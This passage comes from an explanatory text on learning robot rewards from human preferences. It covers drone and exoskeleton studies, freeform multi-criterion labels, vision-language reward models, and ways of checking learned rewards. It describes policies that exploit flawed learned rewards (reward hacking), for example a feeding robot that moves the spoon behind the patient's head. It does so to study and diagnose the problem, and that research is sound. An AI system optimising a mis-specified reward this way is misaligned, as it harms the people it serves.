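### How the human-trained policy was judged

Merk and colleagues therefore had the annotator look at versions saved during training and pick the final policy, instead of using the formula to choose it. They ran that policy on a real 220-gram drone without further training, and it flew continuous powerloops. Three other policies also did so, one trained directly on the formula, one with PrefPPO, and one with REC on synthetic labels. The flights show that all four policies transfer from simulation to a real drone, but they don't show that human labels produced better loops.

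The team also taught the drone a vertical figure-eight, made of two connected powerloops, using only human labels and the same settings. This manoeuvre had no hand-written reward, and the real drone performed it. As with the 2017 backflip, the evidence is pictures and a video.

In a stronger test, new judges would compare the four policies without knowing which was which. The Walker experiment also lacked this kind of comparison. The test would need several training runs per method because the results vary so much, and several camera angles because judgments depend on the viewpoint, as Merk and colleagues acknowledge. Repeating some pairs would show how consistent the judges are. If they preferred the human-trained policy to the formula-trained one in 70 of 100 comparisons, that would be direct evidence that people like its flying better.

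### Gaits that only the wearer can judge

Only the wearer of an exoskeleton can feel whether it is comfortable, whereas anyone can watch a drone. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) worked with Atalante, a leg exoskeleton with 12 motorised joints that can walk without crutches. Engineers calculate its gaits in advance by minimising some quantity, often the energy needed for walking. Nobody knows which quantity to minimise to get the most comfortable gait. Measuring the wearer's own energy use doesn't help because Atalante does the walking.

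Their algorithm, CoSpar, searches a library of these gaits. It models comfort as a Gaussian process, like the reward for the mini-golf robot, so a comparison between two step lengths also changes the estimates for similar ones. In the experiments with people, each trial had four steps:

1. The program randomly draws one plausible comfort function from its current belief.
2. The exoskeleton walks with the gait that scores highest on this function.
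3. The wearer compares the gait with the previous one, or reports no preference. The wearer can also ask for a longer or shorter step.
4. The program updates its belief. It treats a request as a label that prefers the suggested gait to the current one.

Suppose the program estimates the comfort of a 12-centimetre step at 5, give or take 0.5, and that of a 16-centimetre step at 4, give or take 2. If the two estimates are independent, the longer step will win in about three draws out of ten. The program therefore still tries it sometimes, but soon drops gaits that are almost certainly worse. Sadigh and colleagues instead chose their driving questions to narrow down the user's weights. Avoiding bad options matters more with an exoskeleton, because the wearer has to walk in every gait being compared and can't judge it on a screen, as a driver can with a terrible trajectory.

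Tucker and colleagues first checked CoSpar on a simulated two-legged walker whose energy use they could calculate for each step length. A synthetic teacher always preferred the gait that used less energy, and the estimated comfort function soon peaked at the step length that used the least. On 100 invented functions of two variables, requests for changes sped up learning in every setting tested. Neither check shows whether a person's comfort behaves like these functions.

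### Asking the wearer again

Tucker and colleagues tested CoSpar's predictions with three able-bodied wearers. After 20 trials with step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres, each wearer walked with the gaits that had the highest, average and lowest predicted comfort, in random order, and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three rankings matched the predictions, which would happen by chance with a probability of 1 in 216. Even so, the test is fairly easy, because a comfort model can be quite inaccurate and still tell its best gait from its worst.

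In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) extended the search to six parameters: the length, duration, width and height of each step, and the roll and pitch of the pelvis. Ten values for each parameter give a million possible gaits, too many for CoSpar to update after every answer. The new algorithm, LineCoSpar, draws a random line through the best gait found so far and considers only points on this line and gaits that already appear in the labels. With ten points per line, it considers at most 68 gaits on the thirtieth trial. The next trial uses a line in another direction, so the search can gradually reach any combination of parameters.

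Six able-bodied people with no experience of exoskeletons each completed 30 trials in about an hour. Each person then compared their predicted best gait with random ones four times, without being told that the search was over. They preferred the predicted gait in 20 of the 24 comparisons. Four people chose it every time, one chose it three times, and one chose it only once. Four comparisons are too few to judge any individual result, but the last person's answers suggest that the search failed for them.

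The answers also show why a general formula for comfort is hard to find. Tucker and colleagues tested one formula that favours keeping the body's centre of mass close to the centre of pressure under the feet, as in slow, carefully balanced walking. It correctly predicted all the fifth wearer's preferences, but only 37.5% to 75% of the others'. Another formula, which favours more dynamic walking, correctly predicted all the first two wearers' preferences but only 12.5% of the fifth's. These percentages come from only a few comparisons per person, but they suggest that people want different things from the machine. *ROIAL* (2020) maps a wearer's preferences over the whole range of gaits while avoiding those the wearer finds unpleasant. The thesis *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) reports that, with three wearers and four parameters, the maps agreed in some respects and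 differed in others.

### Random opponents and close ones

Later experiments with hip exoskeletons, which assist a person's own walking, use similar checks. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025) learned the weights of six features of the motor assistance, such as the strength and timing of its peaks. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) also tuned six parameters, but used a Gaussian process and concentrated the search on settings near those the wearer seemed to like.

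| Study | Wearers | Search | Alternatives offered afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker and colleagues (CoSpar) | 3 | 20 trials | Gaits with average and lowest predicted comfort | Every ranking matched |
| Tucker and colleagues (LineCoSpar) | 6 | 30 trials | Random gaits | Predicted best chosen in 20 of 24 comparisons |
| Ramella and colleagues | 8 | 12 comparisons | Altered versions of the preferred setting | Mostly consistent, but the check failed for four people when rise times changed |
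| Liu and colleagues | 5 | 20 comparisons at each speed | Random settings | Optimised setting chosen 90.7% of the time |

Liu and colleagues found that wearers chose the optimised setting less often when the random alternative resembled it. A high success rate against random settings therefore shows that the search found a good region, but not that it found the best setting within it.

Ramella and colleagues used a harder test, in which they changed the preferred setting itself. They think the four people were less sensitive to rise time, which is how long the assistance takes to reach its peak. But the search may have failed to find the best rise time for them, and the test can't distinguish these explanations. Some of the changes also took the assistance outside the range used in the search, which would make the preferred setting easier to choose.

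None of the four studies compared a wearer's best setting with another wearer's, which would be the most direct test of whether the method adapts to individuals or just finds something that suits most people. A comparison with the default setting would also be useful. In *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, one participant completed a search for the most comfortable artificial ankle setting, then ranked the final setting against two others. The participant's favourite was the setting the search had started from.

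Other researchers later tried to shorten the search. According to the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station*, one system for ankle exoskeletons starts with a neural network trained on earlier users' preferences, then generates new settings after each choice. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (2026), Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues gave 11 people a thumbstick to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton themselves, without a search algorithm. Everyone found a preferred setting, in 11 minutes on average. These settings reduced the energy used in walking by 16.6% compared with wearing the exoskeleton without assistance. Changing any one timing by up to 8% of a stride had no significant effect on energy use, so people apparently weren't choosing by effort alone. Without a direct comparison, it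 is unclear whether an algorithm would have found settings they liked better.

A person can practically tune only a handful of numbers with a thumbstick. The drone's policy has almost 20,000 adjustable weights, so Merk and colleagues needed a learned reward that could score millions of simulated steps. *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that few exoskeleton studies have used preferences to train policies this complex, and that long sessions can tire the wearer. Tucker and colleagues also point out that a person's preferences may change over time. Their wearers were all able-bodied, and they expect people with paraplegia, for whom walking exoskeletons could matter most, to have different preferences.

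## Freeform Preference Learning: separate judgments of speed, care and quality

The drone annotator compared 1.25-second clips, which are short enough for one overall judgment. A robot setting a table has to place two plates, a cup and cutlery in a single run, and it may do some of this well and some badly. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues let people judge such runs separately on speed, hygiene, care or any other criterion they can put into words. People can name parts of the true reward for these tasks, even though nobody can write down the whole of it.

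One example in the paper is a robot arm that moves toast from a tray to a plate. In one run it grips the toast with its fingers, which is unhygienic. In another it uses a spatula, as it should, but drops the toast. Asked only which run is better, two sensible people may well give opposite answers. Their labels then cancel out, even though both would agree on which run was more hygienic.

Cutting the runs into short clips makes this worse in long tasks, because one clip may show the first plate and the other the cutlery. Torne and colleagues therefore show annotators two complete runs side by side. For each criterion, the annotator picks the better run or marks them as tied.

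### One reward function for many criteria

The learned reward r(τ | l) scores a run τ on a criterion l, written as ordinary text. Each criterion gets its own Bradley-Terry comparison, and the loss adds these up over all the labelled pairs:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{pairs}}\ \sum_{k} \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(\text{preferred run} \mid l_k)-r(\text{other run} \mid l_k))}}$$

The program drops ties. Different pairs can have different criteria, so an annotator who notices something new can simply add it.

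The network that computes r is a version of Qwen 3.5 VL, a pretrained vision-language model. It receives the criterion as a question, such as "What is the score for speed?", followed by up to 20 moments from the run, each filmed by two cameras. Because the model's pretraining included language, labels for "fast" should also help it score "speed". Designers don't have to program the criteria, but the network has to learn from the labels what a word like "careful" looks like on video.

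The reward of a run is a sum over its prefixes, meaning the recording up to each moment:

$$r(\tau \mid l) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} g(o_{1:i},\, l)$$

Here o₁:ᵢ contains the images from the start of the run to moment i, and g is the network's score for that moment. The earlier images matter because a plate on the table looks the same whether the robot set it down or dropped it.

Suppose run A sets the table quickly but drops the small plate from a few centimetres up, while run B takes much longer and puts everything down gently. The predictions listed in the table are invented examples of what a partly trained network might output.

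| Criterion | Predicted reward of A | Predicted reward of B | Annotator's label | Probability of that label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.0 | 0.5 | A | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Carefulness | −0.5 | 1.0 | B | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Formality | 0.3 | 0.3 | Tie | – | None |

Training will widen both gaps, in opposite directions. If the same annotators had given only overall verdicts and split evenly, the network would have fit those verdicts best by giving A and B equal rewards, and it would have learned nothing about speed or care from this pair.

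### Scores as instructions

Torne and colleagues use the scores as part of the robot's instructions, rather than averaging the criteria and training a policy on the result. They first standardise the scores for each criterion by subtracting their mean over all recorded runs and dividing by their standard deviation. This also removes the additive constant and the scale, which preference labels don't determine.

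If speed has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, run A scores 1.2 and run B scores 0.2. If carefulness has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, A scores −1.0 and B scores 1.5. The policy then learns to reproduce run A's actions when given the instructions "set up the table, speed: 1.2, carefulness: −1.0", and run B's when given "speed: 0.2, carefulness: 1.5". After training, a user can ask for "speed: 1.2, carefulness: 1.5", a combination neither run achieved.

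This method trains the robot to imitate labelled recordings, whereas most earlier experiments used trial and error. The robot never searches for behaviour that the learned reward overrates, so it has less opportunity for reward hacking. But it needs recordings of reasonably good behaviour. The robot can collect more recordings by running the new policy, after which people label them and both networks train again.

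### Four tasks on a real arm

The real-world tasks all used a Franka arm, and training started from π0.5, a pretrained policy that turns camera images and text into movements. The arm had to set a table, plate toast, fold a pair of shorts three times, or put a cube into whichever of three bowls the experimenter named. Each task had between 239 and 325 labelled pairs. The table gives success rates from about 20 trials of each method on each task.

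| Method | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitation of demonstrations and successful robot runs | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall preferences, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall preferences, more pairs to match the number of labels | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
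| Freeform preferences | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The reported gain of 38 percentage points (75% versus 37%) covers only these four tasks, although the paper's abstract attributes it to all six. The cube task inflates the gain somewhat because the other methods gave the experimenter no working way to specify a bowl, so they would succeed about one time in three by chance. Without the cube task, the averages are 73% and 40%, still a gain of 33 points.

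With about 20 trials, the toast result is convincing, but the shorts result is less so because the difference between 55% and 30% is about 1.7 standard errors.

Comparing the last two rows is the fairest test of separate criteria, since both methods train the policy the same way. For toast, the overall-preference method received one label on each of 1,492 pairs, while the freeform method got a similar number of labels from 295 pairs. For shorts, matching the number was too expensive, so the overall method had 1,336 labels against a possible 2,390. Annotators were about 1.85 times faster per label when they answered several questions about the same two videos, but a pair with five criteria would still take about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one question.

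### Scoring success without a true reward

No simulator could score the real runs, and Torne and colleagues give no written rubric for success. The standard error for the table task is 2 points, much smaller than 20 pass-or-fail runs would produce, so the runs probably received partial credit for individual items. Care evidently affected the assessment, since Torne and colleagues criticise the baselines for putting plates in the right places but dropping them. How gently a plate has to land is unclear. Three of the four authors ran the robot experiments and collected the preferences. If they also scored the runs, their idea of success may have been close to the criteria the freeform method learned from.

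The two simulated tasks avoid this problem because their code contains a success condition, which serves as a benchmark reward. In object rearrangement, the arm has to put bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping either. The freeform method succeeded 84% of the time, and learning from overall preferences with the same number of labels succeeded 79% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. Methods that learned only from success and failure succeeded less than 20% of the time.

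Another comparison on this task suggests that much of the benefit comes from giving the policy scores as instructions. One policy was trained on the same freeform reward, but with the criteria averaged into a single number that weighted the recorded runs. It succeeded only 18% of the time. A policy trained on overall preferences did far better, even though it had only one criterion, and it received scores as instructions.

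### Fast on the right peg

The second simulated task tests whether a policy can combine behaviours that never occurred together. The arm places a nut on one of two pegs. The demonstrations include fast and slow runs to the left peg but only slow runs to the right one. Annotators compared 100 pairs on speed and choice of peg. The experimenters then asked the policy for a fast run to the right peg.

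The freeform policy succeeded every time and took 253 time steps on average. The policy trained on overall preferences, with the same number of labels, succeeded 95% of the time but needed 392 steps. It had apparently learned which peg to use but not to make the same movement faster.

The freeform policy could also switch to the left peg without retraining, again with a 100% success rate. The overall-preference policies also reached the left peg in 96% to 97% of runs, presumably because a low overall score had come to mean "left", although they were slow there too. Torne and colleagues nevertheless present the switch as something only their method can do well.

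The simulation results come from a simplified version of the method. The networks received exact positions instead of images, and each criterion had its own output instead of a text description. The results therefore support using separate criteria, but they don't show whether a network can understand criteria written in words.

### Who names the criteria, and what they leave out

For most of the real tasks, the researchers fixed the criteria in advance. Only the toast annotators clearly chose their own. The paper describes the shorts criteria both as fixed and as written by annotators, who first asked whether each fold had happened and later looked for wrinkles. Even when annotators choose the criteria, someone still has to decide which ones the robot will follow. The toast annotators used 41 labels, which fall into six topics, and the final policy used five: speed, smoothness, damage to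 the toast, hygiene and quality of plating.

The labels also don't show how to trade one criterion against another. In the table-setting example, they record that A was faster and B more careful, but not whether the time saved is worth a dropped plate. An overall preference does contain that information, though it is noisy. Sadigh and colleagues designed their driving questions to learn this trade-off, in the form of unknown weights on known features.

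The freeform method requires the user to choose a target for every criterion. If the robot can't physically meet the targets for both speed and care, the combination is unlike any recorded run, and the training doesn't determine which target the robot will miss. Torne and colleagues leave choosing targets automatically to future work.

A criterion that no annotator names gets no score. Suppose the fast runs also swing the knife past a person sitting at the table, and no annotator mentions it. A policy asked for speed will probably swing the knife too, because it copies how fast runs look in the recordings. Two named criteria can also be confused with each other. If every slow run is also careful, the network can predict the carefulness labels perfectly by measuring slowness, and a request for a fast, careful run then becomes a request for a run that is both fast and slow. Recording some runs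 that are fast and careful or slow and careless would fix this.

### Letting a vision-language model rank the results

Freeform labels provide more information per viewing, but people still have to watch hundreds of pairs. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs tried to replace the annotator in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*. They used GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model from OpenAI, to rank three, four or five images of a simulated arm by progress on a task. People find long rankings tiring, but a model can produce one in a single call.

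They fit the reward with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining item. If three images have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of choosing the first image from all three is e²/(e² + e + 1) ≈ 0.67, and the probability of then choosing the second over the third is e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73. The full ranking therefore has a probability of about 0.49.

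Each policy trained for 100,000 steps, during which a model labelled four groups or pairs in each of 182 rounds. The simulator's own success test then scored 20 attempts per policy. The table shows averages over five seeds.

| Source of the labels | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of three images | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of four | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of five | 81% | 54% | 26% |
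| Single pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Single pairs, with a written analysis first (RL-VLM-F) | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Oracle baseline | 86% | 100% | 88% |

The model's labels were good enough for the drawer but fell far short of the oracle on the other two tasks. Rankings had no clear advantage over pairs, since most of the differences were small compared with the variation between seeds. Breaking each ranking into its implied pairs and using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss worked about as well as using a ranking loss. The two losses did not differ significantly at any of the three ranking sizes after Katkuri and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. With only one ranking of three images per round, success on the drawer averaged 49% and ranged from 0% to 85% between seeds.

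Katkuri and colleagues also tested under favourable conditions. They chose tasks whose completion is easy to see, moved the camera closer to the object and made the robot transparent so it wouldn't block the view. The models they tried were sensitive to camera position and did poorly on tasks that involve grasping. A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policy in a preliminary test on a simple reaching task.

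### Reward models trained on many robots

A more ambitious alternative is a reward model that works for new tasks without new labels. It takes a video and a written instruction and outputs a score. The main obstacle is training data, because most large collections of robot recordings contain successful demonstrations and few failures.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created examples of failure from successful videos by cutting some short before the task was finished and pairing others with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is changed to cleaning the pot. They combined these with real successes and failures that people had scored, for a total of about 45,000 training examples. They then trained two versions of Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to rate progress from 1 (none)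 to 5 (complete).

They tested 22 models on 2,831 further examples, each with a score checked by one person. The larger RoboReward model was off by 0.67 points on average, ahead of GPT-5 mini (0.69), GPT-5 (0.81) and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (0.91), which Google trained specifically for robotics. The GPT and Gemini models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The top of the ranking is less certain than it looks. GPT-5 mini helped validate the scores, and the human checkers could see its reasoning, which may have favoured it. RoboReward had trained on artificial failures of the same kind as those in the test. On the 1,000 test runs with natural successes and failures, its average error was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the same Qwen model before this training. Accuracy also varied a lot between robots, with an average error of 1.39 on one two-armed robot.

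Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues then used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks that were new to the reward models. For comparison, a person marked each attempt as a success or failure. Success rates are over 20 trials.

| Reward during training | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
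| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Gemini often made mistakes that a person would catch immediately. It gave 5 out of 5 when the gripper had slipped past the handle and the drawer was still closed, and 2 out of 5 when the drawer was open. It also gave full marks while the monkey was still hanging above the towel. When asked to describe the closed-drawer video, it reported a firm grasp and a pull, neither of which the video clearly shows. It seems to have described what usually happens when a robot opens a drawer.

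#### Adding comparisons to progress scores

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) combines progress scores with preferences. Progress is easy to define for a successful demonstration, where the halfway point can count as 50%, but much harder for a failed run in which the robot picks up a cup, drops it and tries again. A failed run is still clearly worse than a successful one, so the pair can provide a preference label without anyone scoring the failure. Other pairs contrast a correct run with a run of a different task, or a normal video with one that partly plays in reverse, so that the robot appears to undo its work.

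Robometer's training data contain more than a million runs from 21 kinds of robot. To test the model, Liang and colleagues recorded 976 new runs at three institutions and checked whether it correctly ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one. Robometer scored 0.64, which would mean it ordered about 82% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47.

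Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding preferences raised this to 0.54 even without failed runs, and to 0.64 with them. The progress-only model was nearly as good as the full model at recognising that a successful run moves steadily toward its goal, so a test with only successful runs would have shown little difference between the two.

Training a real robot arm with Robometer's rewards raised its success rate on one task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, while training with the smaller RoboReward model reached 55%. On a two-stage task, the success rates were 70% with Robometer and 20% with RoboReward. According to Liang and colleagues, RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

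Robometer receives only a handful of images from each run, so it can fail to account for an important event in a long task. It can't detect contact force or a weak grip until something visibly goes wrong, and it may miss rare kinds of failure. On 100 runs with a new robot setup, its F1 score for detecting failures (which accounts for both missed failures and false alarms) averaged 0.81 out of 1, but was 0.58 for folding a towel.

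Neither RoboReward nor Robometer replaces the separate criteria of the freeform method. RoboReward's scale depends on the final state, so a robot that drops an unbreakable plate into the right place can get a 5. Robometer follows the whole run but also learns mainly about progress and completion. These models might replace people in judging whether the table is set, but people would still have to judge whether the robot set it with care.

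Reward models can also be sensitive to wording. RoboRMBench, a benchmark by Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, contains 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 rephrased instructions with the same meaning. Rephrasing the instruction often changed a reward model's progress score substantially, and sometimes turned a failure into a success although the video was identical. The freeform reward also depends on text, so if it scores "carefulness" and "gentle handling" very differently, a user's choice of words will affect how the robot treats the plates.

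## Accurate on labels, wrong in action: how a learned reward is checked

A learned reward can correctly predict nearly all the labels held out of training and still lead a robot to learn the wrong behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced this failure in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, even though they gave the reward network up to 52,326 correct labels and every measurement needed to compute the benchmark reward.

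In Reacher, a jointed arm must touch a target. In two tasks from a simulator of assistive robots, a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on the patient's arm. In the fourth, a small spacecraft must land. The recorded runs came from an expert policy that took random actions 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time, and an oracle teacher compared every pair among 324 runs. Tien and colleagues then trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps. Each pair of numbers in the table, averaged over three seeds, gives the result for this policy first and then for one trained directly on the benchmark reward.

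| Task | Held-out accuracy | Return under the learned reward | Return under the benchmark reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |
| Lunar lander | 94.3% | −1.4 / −6.3 | −747.1 / 178.6 | – |

In all four tasks, the bad policy had a higher return under the learned reward than the good one. The training algorithm had therefore optimized the learned reward as intended, and the error was in the reward itself.

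More labels did not reliably help. Success at feeding rose from 6% to 60% as the number of labels increased from 780 to 52,326. On Reacher, however, the benchmark return fell from −13.3 to −42.7 while held-out accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%.

The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look. The test used 1,770 pairs from 60 further runs. If the six levels of randomness were equally common, about 85% of those pairs compared runs with different levels. Anything that changes with the amount of randomness would help predict these labels, even if it had nothing to do with the task.

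### How a good predictor becomes a bad goal

The failure develops in four steps:

1. In the labelled runs, some feature rises and falls with the true reward.
2. The network uses this feature because it predicts the labels, and nothing in the loss favours the real cause over a stand-in that fits equally well.
3. The held-out runs come from the same source, so the feature predicts their labels too.
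4. The new policy pushes the feature beyond the range in the labelled runs. The correlation breaks, but the learned reward keeps rising.

In the feeding task, nearly all runs bring the spoon toward the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. The two are equal in front of the face, but behind it the signed difference is negative, so reducing it moves the spoon farther from the mouth.

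Suppose the true reward is minus the spoon's distance from the mouth in centimetres. Nineteen recorded runs end 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 38 centimetres in front of the mouth, and one ends 5 centimetres behind it. The learned reward counts positions behind the mouth as negative distances.

| Final position of the spoon | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 38 cm in front | −38 | −38 |
| 2 cm in front | −2 | −2 |
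| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 5 cm behind | −5 | +5 |
| 30 cm behind | −30 | +30 |

The 20 runs form 190 pairs. The learned reward misranks only two, the ones that compare the run ending behind the mouth with those ending 2 and 4 centimetres in front. Its accuracy is 98.9%, yet a policy trained on it will move the spoon as far behind the patient's head as the arm can reach.

Reacher failed in a similar way. Joints moved fast slightly more often in good states, so the network gave a small reward for speed. The new policy folded the arm and spun it far faster than in the labelled runs. The learned reward correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach in the test data, but the folded arms there weren't spinning this fast.

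### Distracting features, label noise and hidden state

Tien and colleagues then tested the effect of removing irrelevant inputs. Reacher's benchmark reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of the motors, but the network also received the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates. Removing these distractors drastically improved the policy, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. Removing distractors didn't help with the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which is part of the true reward. A designer who correctly lists the relevant features can still get a reward that uses one of them wrongly.

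In the itch task, a proper scratch depends on where the tool touches the arm, how far it has moved since the last contact and how hard it presses. The network had all these measurements but never learned to combine them. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added a single input that recorded whether a scratch had just happened.

They also replaced the oracle with flawed synthetic teachers modelled on those in *B-Pref*. Held-out accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. The noisy teacher mislabelled only about 3% of pairs. Even the Skip teacher's error-free labels led to a far worse policy than the oracle's. Some learned rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%.

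Hidden information caused the clearest failure. In one version of the feeding task, neither the reward network nor the policy could observe the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded 4% of the time. With the food visible, a learned reward led to 97% success (well above the 60% in the main test, so the set-ups evidently differed). A policy trained on the benchmark reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the failure came from the reward network, which couldn't learn what feeding is without that information.

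### Four checks

The table lists the main ways to check a learned reward, roughly from weakest to strongest. The order isn't strict because comparing rewards directly can reveal errors that would matter only in another environment.

| Check | Does it need the true reward? | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | No, only unused labels | Errors on behaviour that the labelled runs don't contain |
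| Distance between the learned and true rewards | Yes, or a trusted substitute | Errors in states that are rare in the sample used for the comparison |
| Return of the policy trained alongside the reward | Yes, or people who judge the behaviour | Errors in states that this policy no longer visits |
| Return of a new policy trained on the frozen reward | Yes, or people who judge the behaviour | Errors that appear only in other environments or after longer training |

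### Held-out accuracy

Held-out accuracy is popular because it is easy to measure and works even when nobody can write down the true reward. Some evidence supports it. Lee and colleagues, who built the RoboReward models, saved versions of a reward model at different stages of training and used each one to train policies on three simulated robot-arm tasks. More accurate versions led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

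This is compatible with the results on Reacher and feeding. The versions there ranged from an untrained base model to a finished one, so they presumably differed much more in accuracy than rewards that all exceed 90%. The policies also started from demonstrations, and the algorithm could only steer them among movements they could already make, so the robot had little opportunity to leave the behaviour on which the reward was accurate. With language models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and rewards of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

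Fluri and colleagues (2025), cited in *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), show that a learned reward with low prediction error can still lead to a large loss of true return after optimisation. Suppose a learned reward overrates one clip in a thousand by 10 points and scores the rest perfectly. Its average error is only 0.01, but if a policy learns to produce only that kind of clip, the reward will overrate every clip it produces by 10 points.

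A reward can also rank outcomes correctly and still be nearly useless for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward can make learning arbitrarily slow. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so scores of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in the right order are perfectly accurate, although such small differences barely affect the policy. Rescaling the reward, as Christiano and colleagues did, helps if all the gaps are small, but it helps less if one rare outcome has a huge score and the common ones have nearly equal scores.

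The trajectory alignment coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), is a related check that measures how well a reward function's ranking of trajectories agrees with human preferences, so it doesn't need the true reward either. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* reports this coefficient instead of policy returns because training policies on its long tasks took too much compute. The paper argues that the coefficient tests how a reward ranks all trajectories, while a policy's return tests only those ranked highest. Testing the whole ranking helps if the evaluation trajectories are varied enough, but they might not include a trajectory like the one with the spoon behind the head, which the reward would rank among the highest.

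### Comparing two reward functions directly

Two rewards can give very different numbers and still favour the same behaviour if they differ only in scale, an added constant or potential shaping. Preference labels often can't detect these differences, so subtracting the true reward, when it is available, from the learned one can show a large gap that is harmless. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces a measure that ignores such differences, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC).

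EPIC first converts each reward into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here the robot moves from state s to state s′ by taking action a, and the capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. In the earlier example of potential shaping, an arm gains 5 points when it grips a cup and loses 5 when it lets go. The standard form adds the average reward for leaving the new state and subtracts the average for leaving the old one, which cancels both the gain and the loss. The last term removes any constant added to the reward.

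The program then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so equivalent rewards have a distance of 0. Unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, and opposite rewards have a distance of 1.

The result depends on the sample. In the earlier example, the distance between the true and learned rewards is 0 if every sampled position of the spoon is in front of the mouth, and 0.71 if the positions are spread evenly on both sides.

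Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this weakness with a reward they called Mirage. In a maze where a point has to go around a wall to reach a goal, Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more than the goal does. Mirage's distance to the true reward was 0.017 in a sample from random movement and 0.00005 in a sample from an expert. A reward learned from preferences looked worse, with distances of 0.069 and 0.100. Yet policies trained on the preference-based reward had an average return of −5.6, close to the −5.2 from the true reward, while those trained on Mirage got −30.4. Mirage's distance was large, at 0.397, only in a sample that mixed random and expert movement.

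The same thing happened on the feeding task without a deliberate trap. Tien and colleagues measured the EPIC distance from the true reward for rewards learned from noisy labels and from error-free labels. The reward learned from noisy labels seemed closer to the true reward on the labelled runs (0.136 against 0.165), but it was further away on the states that the policies visited during training (0.164 against 0.130).

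Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between the learned and true rewards limits how much true return the best policy for the learned reward can lose. The limit can be very loose, because it is proportional to a number K that measures how badly the sample covers the states the policies visit. For a grid of 100 squares with four actions, K can be as large as 40,000 even when the sample is spread evenly over every combination of square, action and next square. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of 1 or −1, the distance would then have to be below about 0.000003 for the limit to be smaller than the largest possible loss.

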